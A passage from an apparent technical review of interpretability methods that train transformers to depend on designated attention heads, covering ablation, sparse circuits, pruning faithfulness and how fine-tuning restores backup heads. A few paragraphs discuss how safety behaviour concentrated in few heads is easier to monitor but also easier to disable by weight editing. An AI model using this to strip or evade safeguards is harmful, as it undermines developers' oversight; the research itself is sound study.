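$$L_{\text{swap}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[-\log f_\theta\big(A_{v \leftarrow v(x')}(x) \mid x;\, h \leftarrow h(x')\big)\right].$$

The training target is the algorithm's answer after the swap. Suppose researchers want head 9.9 to carry the answer in IOI. They run the model on the prompt about John and Mary, replace head 9.9's output with its output on the prompt whose answer is "Bob", and use a loss that rewards "Bob". The other name movers still process the original prompt and promote "Mary", so training has to weaken them or make head 9.9 outweigh them.

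In the two-head model, this is the necessity term for interchange ablation, with its target of −1. With a weight $\mu$ on that term, the loss is

$$(a+b-1)^2 + \mu(b-a+1)^2,$$

which is zero only at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Unlike gradient routing, it also works from $a = b = 1/2$. The swapped model outputs 0 there instead of −1, and the gradient raises $a$ and lowers $b$. This makes the method a better match for a pretrained model that already has backups.

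It also handles a designated head with too little capacity differently from random ablation. If $a$ can't exceed 0.8, random ablation of the other head leaves $b = 0.2$. The swap loss gives

$$b = 0.2\,\frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu},$$

so $b$ vanishes at $\mu = 1$, and the intact output falls to 0.8. At $\mu = 3$, $b$ is −0.1. A heavy weight on swaps therefore trains the other head to oppose the correct answer.

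The loss penalises both kinds of release signal described earlier, because neither makes the model switch to the new answer. It does not penalise a head that only relays a finished answer, so researchers also have to assign the earlier variables to specific heads. For example, they can assign the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads.

Low swap loss doesn't prove that the head is necessary under every kind of ablation. Swaps insert only values that the head produces on real prompts, which in the toy model are close to 1 and −1. A backup that responds only when the head's output is near 0 would contribute nothing in training but could still produce the answer after zero ablation. Testing the finished model with zero and mean ablation would expose this backup.

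Interchange intervention training requires the most knowledge in advance, because researchers need an algorithm as well as a list of heads. An algorithm has been published for indirect object identification (IOI), but not for most behaviours. Training with a wrong algorithm would strongly push the model's computation towards matching it.

### Supervising every layer

Kerce aims for general conditions under which heads specialise instead of training for a particular algorithm. An ordinary transformer receives a training signal only from its final prediction. Kerce's method also reads a prediction from the residual stream after every earlier layer and adds those losses with small weights:

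$$L = L_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \sum_{l=0}^{4} \frac{l+1}{6}\, L_l .$$

Here $L_l$ is the loss of the prediction after layer $l$, in a model with six layers of six heads each. Kerce argues that a layer that has to predict the next token itself can't defer computation to later layers, so fewer redundant pathways accumulate.

Reading a prediction after layer $l$ gives the same result as zero-ablating everything later, so each added loss is a sufficiency term with a fixed ablation set. In the toy model, if $a$ is in the first layer and $b$ in the second, an added loss of $(a-1)^2$ gives $a = 1$, $b = 0$, as random ablation of $b$ does. The added losses favour early layers in general, not any chosen head, and they don't stop two heads in the same layer from sharing a job. Processing did move earlier with the extra losses, and 26% of the model's predictions had settled by the first two layers, compared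 with 5% in a control model.

The control had the same architecture and training data but received a training signal only from its last layer. Both models have a learned gate on each head and keep the token embedding separate from everything the layers add. Kerce expects this separation to reduce hidden redundancy, but in the published equations every layer reads the sum of the two parts, so the calculation is the same as with an ordinary residual stream. The gates are then the only clear difference from a standard transformer, which makes the control more representative of standard transformers than Kerce's caveats suggest.

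After training, Kerce used attention patterns to pick out a pair of "entity" heads and a pair of "anchor" heads in the last layer. Entity heads track the things a text mentions, and anchor heads attend to grammatical reference points. Kerce then zeroed each pair. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points. Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on general knowledge.

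| Task | Heads removed | Test cases | Supervised model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capital letters | entity | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 |
| Matching gender | anchor | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Winograd questions | entity | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 |

Kerce summarises these results as effects 5 to 23 times larger than in the control. The factor of 23 comes from the Winograd questions, where removing the heads slightly improved the supervised model. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect includes zero in both models, so the ratio of the averages means very little. The standard deviation across questions is more informative. It was 6.32 points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control, so the entity heads mattered more for individual questions, whether removing them helped or hurt.

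The capitalisation result is based on eight cases, and the paper gives two versions of it. A chart of the same ablations gives −2.7 for the supervised model and −0.7 for the control. The chart also shows that ablating the control's entity heads lowered performance on gender by 3.3 points, more than ablating the anchor heads did in the supervised model. The factor for gender therefore depends on comparing the same pair of heads in both models, although a different pair had a larger effect in the control.

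Even the larger figures fall far short of showing that the heads are necessary, since the behaviour would have to fail without them. The figures also don't show that training removed backup heads. The ablated heads are in the last attention layer, so no later head could have compensated for them in either model, and only the final MLP and the normalisation could react. The ablated heads in the control may contribute less, or other heads may do the same job in parallel. Ablating heads in an earlier layer and measuring how later heads respond would test the claim about self-repair directly.

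### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the number of connections available to the model on every task. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of entries kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains in their sparsest models. In most parts of the network, they also keep only a quarter of the activations. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so representing one thing in several places uses more of the limited connections.

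The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They learned which nodes to keep and fixed the rest at their average activation on the training data. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so a circuit can include only part of a head.

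Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output. In this case, a reader can identify both the head that carries the answer and the information it copies.

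The sparse models' circuits are sufficient under mean ablation by construction. To test necessity, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, which severely damaged performance. These results apply to the nodes jointly, so they don't establish that each head in the circuit is individually necessary.

Some redundancy can remain even in a model built to avoid waste. In a model that counts how deeply lists are nested, a head in layer 2 averages over the opening brackets and writes the result to one entry of the residual stream. A head in layer 3 does essentially the same calculation and writes to the same entry. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3 from their description by hand and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They checked that this was reasonable by replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's, which hurt performance much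 less than deleting it. Having two heads do this in parallel is still a problem for someone who wants a single necessary head.

For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. To learn about existing models, the team trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in one sparse model and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The results from this method are early and cover two tasks.

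### Whether the sparse circuits are faithful

A researcher on a fellowship programme at Anthropic raised the concern that pruning can find circuits the full model doesn't use. The researcher replicated the finding that weight-sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, then compared the circuits with the full models. The tests used short English sentences. The researcher set pruned nodes to zero rather than to an average because this produced smaller circuits.

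In the first test, pruning had to find a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The full model's training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

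Individual nodes also changed roles. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that attends strongly to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence after pruning. The head still worked because the surviving value channels responded almost only to names.

The clearest evidence came from prompts not used in the pruning. In a simplified version of IOI, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the pronoun that didn't match it. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it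 a probability near zero, so they had followed the wrong rule.

Normalisation explains part of this, because it magnifies the weak signal that remains after pruning. When the researcher fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so fixing the factors isn't a complete remedy.

Gao and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism. They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the strictest standard, which would let researchers replace each ignored node with any value it takes on real text. They argue that fixing nodes at their averages should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so it is unlikely to make the circuit look better than it is. The nonsense task is a counterexample to that reasoning for zero ablation, and possibly for mean ablation. Their necessity test is a better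 defence, since the full model might well not need a circuit that was only a product of the search. Some evidence on this point comes from the replication, where most of the nodes whose removal did the most damage to the full model were missing from the circuits, though many of them seemed only to supply a steady background value.

Gao and colleagues also used their account of the nesting circuit to predict the model's mistakes. If the model averages over brackets, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long lists. An improvised account of the circuit would be unlikely to yield a correct prediction like this, so the result is some of the strongest evidence in their favour. However, it concerns only one circuit, which they had also edited by hand.

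In the discussion that followed, a commenter who works on parameter decomposition proposed using that field's random or adversarial ablations in pruning too, so that the search can't rely on errors that cancel out. The adversary would need limits, such as using one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit noise and break even faithful circuits. The discussion also covered earlier work that used masks to find useful circuits in networks with random weights. One reply compared this to searching through enough scrap metal to find a piece that works as a screw, which doesn't make real screws meaningless.

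The replication attributes the problem to the pruning, not the sparse training. The evidence does not settle whether sparse weights make a model depend on fewer components, but it shows that a small sufficient circuit is poor evidence of which components those are. Circuit Condensation, by contrast, changes the weights to fit the pruned circuit, so the circuit may match the altered model even if it does not match the original. The nonsense task would still be a useful control for this method.

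### Sparse attention after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further to make its attention sparse, while keeping the original loss on ordinary text. This avoids the expense of training a sparse model from scratch. According to the paper, it is an open question whether encouraging sparsity during the original training would lead to different or simpler circuits.

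Sparse attention makes it easier to trace which positions a head reads from, but it doesn't by itself make the head necessary. Two name-mover heads that each attend only to "Mary" have sparse attention and are still interchangeable. To discourage such a pair, the constraint would have to penalize the number of heads as well as the number of positions, and even then training would determine which head remained. The paper suggests combining its method with sparse weights, which would at least penalize the second copy.

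### Which methods let researchers choose the heads

| Method | Fixed in advance | What training enforces | Who chooses the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | a region and its data | only that region learns from the data | researchers |
| Interchange intervention training | an algorithm and a place for each variable | swaps change the answer as the algorithm predicts | researchers |
| Per-layer supervision | the weight on each layer's loss | every layer predicts the next token | training |
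| Weight sparsity | the number of nonzero weights | few connections for any task | training |
| Sparse-attention post-training | a preference for sparse attention | the original loss with sparser attention | training |
| Circuit Condensation | a task and limits on damage | the task survives with few edges | pruning |

Only gradient routing and interchange intervention training let researchers choose heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 before training begins. Gradient routing has the better removal experiment, with a control that isolates the effect of the routing, but it tested added MLP neurons in a model trained from scratch. The argument for using interchange intervention training in a pretrained model with backup heads is based here on its loss function and a toy calculation. Weight-sparse models and Circuit Condensation have stronger evidence that removing a small set of components makes a behaviour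 fail, but researchers learn which components those are only after training.

The two groups of methods could be used in sequence. Pruning would first identify heads that can carry the behaviour, to guard against designating heads that can't. It might keep some heads only because of how the search removed the others, so researchers would have to check the heads' capacity, for example by ablating the other heads in random groups and measuring whether the chosen ones still produce the answer. They would then designate the chosen heads in the original model and train with swaps, adding the necessity term to catch backups that respond only when a head is missing.

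## What removing redundancy costs

Removing a model's alternative pathways can lower its accuracy on the task, disturb its other behaviour, and make its performance on the task easier to disrupt. Later training may also bring the pathways back. Senthil Kumar measured accuracy and perplexity in models trained to rely on a small circuit. The evidence on fragility and later training comes mostly from models not trained for this kind of dependence.

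### Penalty or hard limit

Researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for dependence on the designated heads $D$. One option is a weighted penalty. If $Y(\varnothing)$ is the intact model's accuracy, $Y(D)$ its accuracy without the designated heads, and $c$ the accuracy expected from guessing, the best model is the one that minimises

$$1 - Y(\varnothing) + \lambda\,[\,Y(D) - c\,].$$

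The alternative is to set a hard limit and minimise $Y(D)$ only among models whose intact accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below the original model's. The invented example below compares four versions of a model on a task with two possible answers, so $c = 0.5$. It uses the earlier formula for necessity and assumes that ablating every head leaves accuracy at chance.

| Amount of dependence training | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without the designated heads | Necessity |
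|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Light | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Heavy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The penalty selects the untrained model when $\lambda$ is below about 0.14, medium training between 0.14 and 2.4, and heavy training above 2.4. Heavy training loses 24 more points of accuracy than medium training to remove the last 10 points of leftover ability. No value of $\lambda$ selects light training, because some mixture of the untrained and medium models would have both higher accuracy and less leftover ability. A hard limit of 3 points on lost accuracy selects light training, and a limit of 5 points selects medium training. Heavy training requires a limit of at least 29 points.

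Senthil Kumar chose a hard limit because pruning can cause a sudden collapse, and training with a penalty might allow that collapse if it made the circuit smaller. With a hard limit, a behaviour that is hard to concentrate leads to a larger circuit rather than a damaged model.

Even with a hard limit on lost performance, a search for the smallest circuit tends to lose as much as the limit allows. The limit is also guaranteed only on the data used to check it. On unseen test prompts, 91 of Senthil Kumar's 96 circuits stayed within the permitted 0.05 of their full model's accuracy, and the other five exceeded the limit by a median of 0.009. With every edge open, the median difference in accuracy between the adapted and original models was zero.

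Gradient descent can't follow a pass-or-fail limit directly, so the limit works best combined with a smooth loss. Circuit Condensation trains with a smooth loss inside each round and applies the limit between rounds. Training with the four-term objective could do the same by saving the model regularly and returning to the last version that met the limit.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A plot of intact accuracy against accuracy without the designated heads, with one point for each training setting, shows how much accuracy the intact model loses as it becomes more dependent on those heads. The ideal model keeps its original accuracy when intact and performs at chance without the heads. Where the curve is flat, training removes redundancy with almost no loss of intact accuracy. A steep section suggests that the designated heads have reached the limit of their capacity, like the toy head that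 could supply only 0.8 of the answer.

The plot should show both accuracies as well as the necessity score. In the table, heavy training produces a perfect score because the model has lost much of its ability and what remains depends on the designated heads. Accuracy below chance after an ablation shouldn't count as extra dependence, since a reliably wrong answer still carries information.

The curve also needs a control that receives the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can raise accuracy by itself and so hide a loss from removing pathways. When accuracy is near its ceiling, log-probability is again a better measure. Weight-sparse models have their own curve. At a fixed number of parameters, smaller circuits come with worse predictions.

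### When removing heads raises accuracy

Removing heads can raise the score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal improves performance on a task without retraining. They zeroed each head in a model in turn, kept the ten best candidates, and tested every pair and triple of those. They chose the best set, then measured its effect on separate test questions. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

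| Model | Arithmetic | Questions about a passage | Choosing a continuation | Short Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 13.10 | 2.35 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.30 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 5.20 |

The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The median gain was about 2 points, and Qwen answered 14 more of 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly, so chance may explain part of the smaller gains. Chance is unlikely to explain them all, because the heads were chosen on separate data.

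Removing a head may improve one task but make another worse. To show how, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model with three heads and two tasks. Both tasks include a signal $U$, which is 1 or −1 at random. The right answer doesn't depend on $U$ in task A, but includes $aU$ in task B. The model must treat $U$ the same way in both, so the best compromise is to add $\tfrac{a}{2}U$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. If one head carries $U$ and nothing else, removing it lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises it on task B to $a^2$. The average error doubles, but someone testing only task A would see an improvement.

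Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates the conflicting signal in particular heads of this model. They don't claim that this explains the gains in the language models.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) found similar gains in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. They trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether the model's next token would be correct, and ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier. They then zeroed heads from the top or bottom of the ranking and tested the effect on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. When predicting line endings, the largest model gained 271 correct answers overall, or 13.6% of the sample.

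The gain in normal use could be much smaller, because half of the sampled predictions were mistakes. If the ablation corrected 300 mistakes and spoiled 29 correct predictions, the net gain would also be 271. The same rates would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points in a model that is normally right 90% of the time. Ablating heads at both ends of the ranking gave gains, so the ranking doesn't simply separate harmful heads from useful ones.

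Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits that can each produce the answer. If so, removing alternative pathways could improve accuracy, but they say the idea needs more research. Their results and those of Nguyen and colleagues are equally consistent with some heads making the right answer less likely, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Removing such a head can raise the score without making the model more dependent on the designated heads.

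A score can stay the same after dependence training because two effects cancel out. For example, removing a useful backup might lower the score by 3 points, while removing an interfering head raises it by 3. Researchers could separate the effects by ablating the interfering heads in the original model and comparing the trained model with that stronger baseline.

### Side effects on other text and tasks

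Designated heads usually serve other functions too. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B belong to the circuits for all six tasks tested. One of them, head 10 in layer 4, is an attention sink, meaning it puts most of its attention on a token with little relevant content. Head 18 in layer 15 attends to the information each task needs. From the end of the prompt, it puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true-or-false values in logic problems and 47% on the names in IOI.

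A head uses the same value and output matrices whether it reads a name or a digit. Training it to copy names more strongly could therefore change what it writes during addition, even if its attention pattern stays the same. Attention percentages alone can't show how serious the interference would be, but they show which other tasks to test.

Damage to other behaviour can appear while the trained model is intact, or only after someone removes the designated heads. The second kind matters if the training is meant to allow a clean removal. Detecting both kinds requires several measurements.

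| Measurement | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on text that training never used | general loss of language ability |
| KL divergence for individual tokens | severe changes on rare words |
| Accuracy on tasks that share the designated heads | interference within those heads |
| Accuracy on other tasks without the designated heads, before and after training | other behaviour that has come to rely on them |

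Perplexity on the check prompts isn't enough to measure the harm from removing redundancy. In condensed models, perplexity rose 9% on Wikipedia text, which the procedure doesn't use. Senthil Kumar also tested the models on LAMBADA, another dataset the procedure doesn't use, which contains passages whose last word is hard to guess without the earlier context.

The average loss can also hide severe harm to a small share of tokens. Suppose training affects only one token in a hundred, but makes the correct token twenty times less likely in those cases. The average loss then rises by $\ln(20)/100 \approx 0.03$ and perplexity by 3%, which is within a 5% limit. If the affected tokens were all names, the model would have become much worse at the kind of text that the designated heads serve.

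A head's importance to the trained task doesn't predict its importance to ordinary text. In the codeword model that Xu studied, removing head 15 lowered accuracy on the task by 0.247 and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.019. Removing head 6 lowered accuracy by only 0.036 but raised the loss by 0.034. Head 15 would be the better of the two to designate, because removing it affects the task more and ordinary text less.

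In the same experiment, removing four other first-layer heads raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.340 on a version of the codeword task unlike the training texts, but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10%.

Limiting which weights can change may reduce interference. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic and science questions together. Arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level, which they attribute to conflicts in components that both tasks use. Training only 800 of the model's weight matrices gave clearly better accuracy than training all of them. However, 800 matrices from the arithmetic circuit did no better than 800 chosen at random, so the benefit seems to have come from changing less of the model.

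### Fragility of a single route

A behaviour with one route fails whenever that route fails. Suppose the route needs three heads, and some form of damage has a 2% chance of disabling each one. The behaviour has a $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, chance of failing. With two such routes that fail independently, the chance is 0.35%. Real routes are less independent than this. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit, for example, use the same signal about the repeated name as the primary name movers, so they don't protect against losing that signal.

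Compressing a model's weights to save memory, pruning the model for speed or fine-tuning it for another purpose can all unintentionally damage a head that the behaviour depends on. An unusual prompt could also lead the head to attend to the wrong position, and no other head would be available to supply the answer.

Redundancy protects a model better against losing random heads than against losing the heads that matter most. In Katzy and colleagues' experiments, accuracy declined gradually as they zeroed random heads. When they zeroed enough heads from either end of their ranking, accuracy collapsed and every prediction that had been right became wrong. In the smallest model, this happened after they zeroed 100 to 400 of its 720 heads, depending on the task and which end of the ranking they started from.

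Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train safety behaviour to depend less on a few attention heads, because they regard that concentration as a weakness. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, they randomly drop heads during training to spread the behaviour over more of them. They report that the resulting models are more robust and remain generally useful. The method fits the earlier toy calculation, in which ablating every head at random while still rewarding the right answer created backups.

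Making a behaviour easy to inspect conflicts with making it hard to disable. If the behaviour depends on only a few heads, developers have less to monitor, but anyone able to change the weights also has less to disable. Spreading it across more heads makes it harder to remove, by accident or on purpose, but also harder to verify. Redundancy can also hide damage, because if a backup replaces a failing head, the output stays correct and nobody may notice until the backup fails too.

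Developers have reason to concentrate an unwanted ability in a few heads so that they can switch it off, but a safeguard that must survive damage is better spread across many. If developers also want to monitor the safeguard, the choice depends on whether undetected failure or deliberate removal is the greater risk.

A partial compromise is to allow redundancy within the designated set of heads but not outside it. The four heads in Xu's model were roughly like this, since they were necessary as a group but not individually. To train for this, researchers could randomly ablate some of the designated heads and still reward the right answer, as long as at least one capable head remains. When the whole set is ablated, they would train the model towards chance performance. They would have to leave out the term that makes each head individually necessary, because it penalises this redundancy.

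### Later training can restore alternative pathways

Nothing preserves the result of dependence training if someone later trains the model with an ordinary loss. The two-head model shows how a backup could return. Suppose dependence training has produced $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and later training raises the target output from 1 to 2. Both heads receive the same gradient, so each grows by 0.5, giving $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$. Removing $a$ now leaves 0.5, so the model again answers correctly without its designated head. Training on correct answers has a similar effect in a language model, because the loss keeps falling as the margin between the right and wrong answers grows.

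Chhabra and colleagues found this kind of growth in their IOI experiments on GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning strengthened the original heads and brought others into the circuit. The researchers used 6,360 prompts and searched for the circuit again after different numbers of passes through the data. After three passes, the direct contribution of head 10.10, formerly a backup head, had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

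Chhabra and colleagues measured what the added components contributed by comparing the logit differences of the new and original circuits, each run in the fine-tuned model.

| Passes through the data | Size of new circuit (% of model) | Logit difference, new circuit | Part due to added components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
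| 25 | 2.25 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The circuit kept growing, but the added components' share of the logit difference fell from 19% after three passes to under 2% after a hundred. By the end, the original heads therefore accounted for nearly all of the logit difference on normal prompts. The added components could still have mattered as backups, because a backup can contribute little on normal prompts. Self-repair after head 9.9 was removed grew steadily with fine-tuning until an abrupt change late in training. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads explain the increase, but they did not test this.

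How much later training enlarges a circuit probably depends on the type of training. In the same study, the IOI circuits in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics and Wikipedia text occupied 1.92% to 1.95% of the model, about the same as after one to three passes through the IOI prompts. Training on unrelated text may therefore be less likely to enlarge a circuit than long training on the task itself.

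A damaged mechanism can also come back quickly. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on prompts with wrong endings. When the wrong ending was the repeated name, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five passes. When it was a random name, the name movers stopped copying the correct name. In both cases, a little more training on prompts with correct endings restored performance and a circuit much like the original, with some extra heads.

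This recovery suggests a risk for dependence training, though it doesn't test such training directly. A model with a logit difference of −11.06 still distinguishes the name that occurred twice from the other name, so retraining only has to reverse its preference. A necessity term that targets chance performance is meant to remove that information from the alternative pathway, and restoring it might take longer. But if training only reduced a backup's output, the weights that compute the answer would remain, and later training could easily restore their effect.

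Even if the model keeps relying on a small set of heads, they may not remain the same ones. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits during the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured the change between weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by adding up how much the effect $I_e$ of each edge $e$ had changed:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left| I_e(\theta) - I_e(\theta') \right|,$$

scaled to allow comparison between tasks. Connections in attention changed much more than those in MLPs. In one experiment on making a model forget how to do induction, the distances were 1.25 and 0.89. Large changes occurred even on a task that the model already performed with 100% accuracy.

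The distance doesn't show whether new heads took over or the same heads grew stronger, as Chhabra and colleagues mostly saw. But Chen and colleagues report that many important components changed in a task on gendered pronouns, so strengthening isn't the whole explanation. They argue that a circuit found before fine-tuning is an outdated guide to what the model will use afterwards. In a preliminary test on arithmetic, they fine-tuned the model freely, located the new circuit, and then used it to choose which weights to train, starting again from the original model. This worked better than choosing the weights with the original circuit.

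They also conclude that locating components works better for factual knowledge, which they associate with MLPs, than for skills that rely on attention. The evidence for this contrast is thin because the gains were small in both cases. When they made models forget a set of biology facts, choosing components by circuit instead of at random improved forgetting by 0.020 and performance on other questions by 0.016. For induction, the gains were 0.003 and 0.008. Their finding that attention circuits move more is better supported, and it is still a problem for any method that designates attention heads.

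More encouragingly, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the overall algorithm usually stayed the same even as individual heads took on roles and lost them. They followed circuits for four short tasks through the original training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. An explanation of how the model solves IOI may therefore remain accurate even after the heads involved change. But a monitor attached to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 depends on those particular heads keeping their roles. They studied continued pretraining, not fine-tuning, so the heads may change at a different rate after deployment.

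Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, might spread a behaviour further. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four mathematics models with about 7 billion parameters before and after such training. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every edge on questions that each model answered correctly both before and after. In the three models that learned from their own new attempts, importance generally rose on average and became less concentrated in a few edges. In one setting, DeepSeek-Math's average rose by 7%, and kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme, fell from 303 to 189. The fourth model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, and its changes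 were less consistent.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the wider spread as greater redundancy, but their measurements can't establish that. An edge can be important because it supports another edge, without being able to replace it. Their graph also treats each attention layer as one unit, so it can't show whether more heads within a layer took part. Ablating heads before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the model had come to depend less on particular heads.

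Cloud and colleagues' gradient-routing experiment is the closest test of whether dependence lasts in a model trained for it. They deleted the designated neurons and then retrained the model on 64 forest stories. This measured how easily a deleted ability returns, but not whether an intact model would develop a second route while its designated components still work. Senthil Kumar's main results do not answer that question either, because they describe condensed models before any further training.

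To test directly whether backups return, researchers could fine-tune a condensed model and a copy of the original on the same data, using ordinary text in one run and IOI prompts in another. At regular intervals, they would ablate the retained heads and search for new backups with conditional co-ablation. If accuracy without the retained heads rose again, they could repeat the run with the necessity term still in the loss to see whether it keeps the backups from returning.
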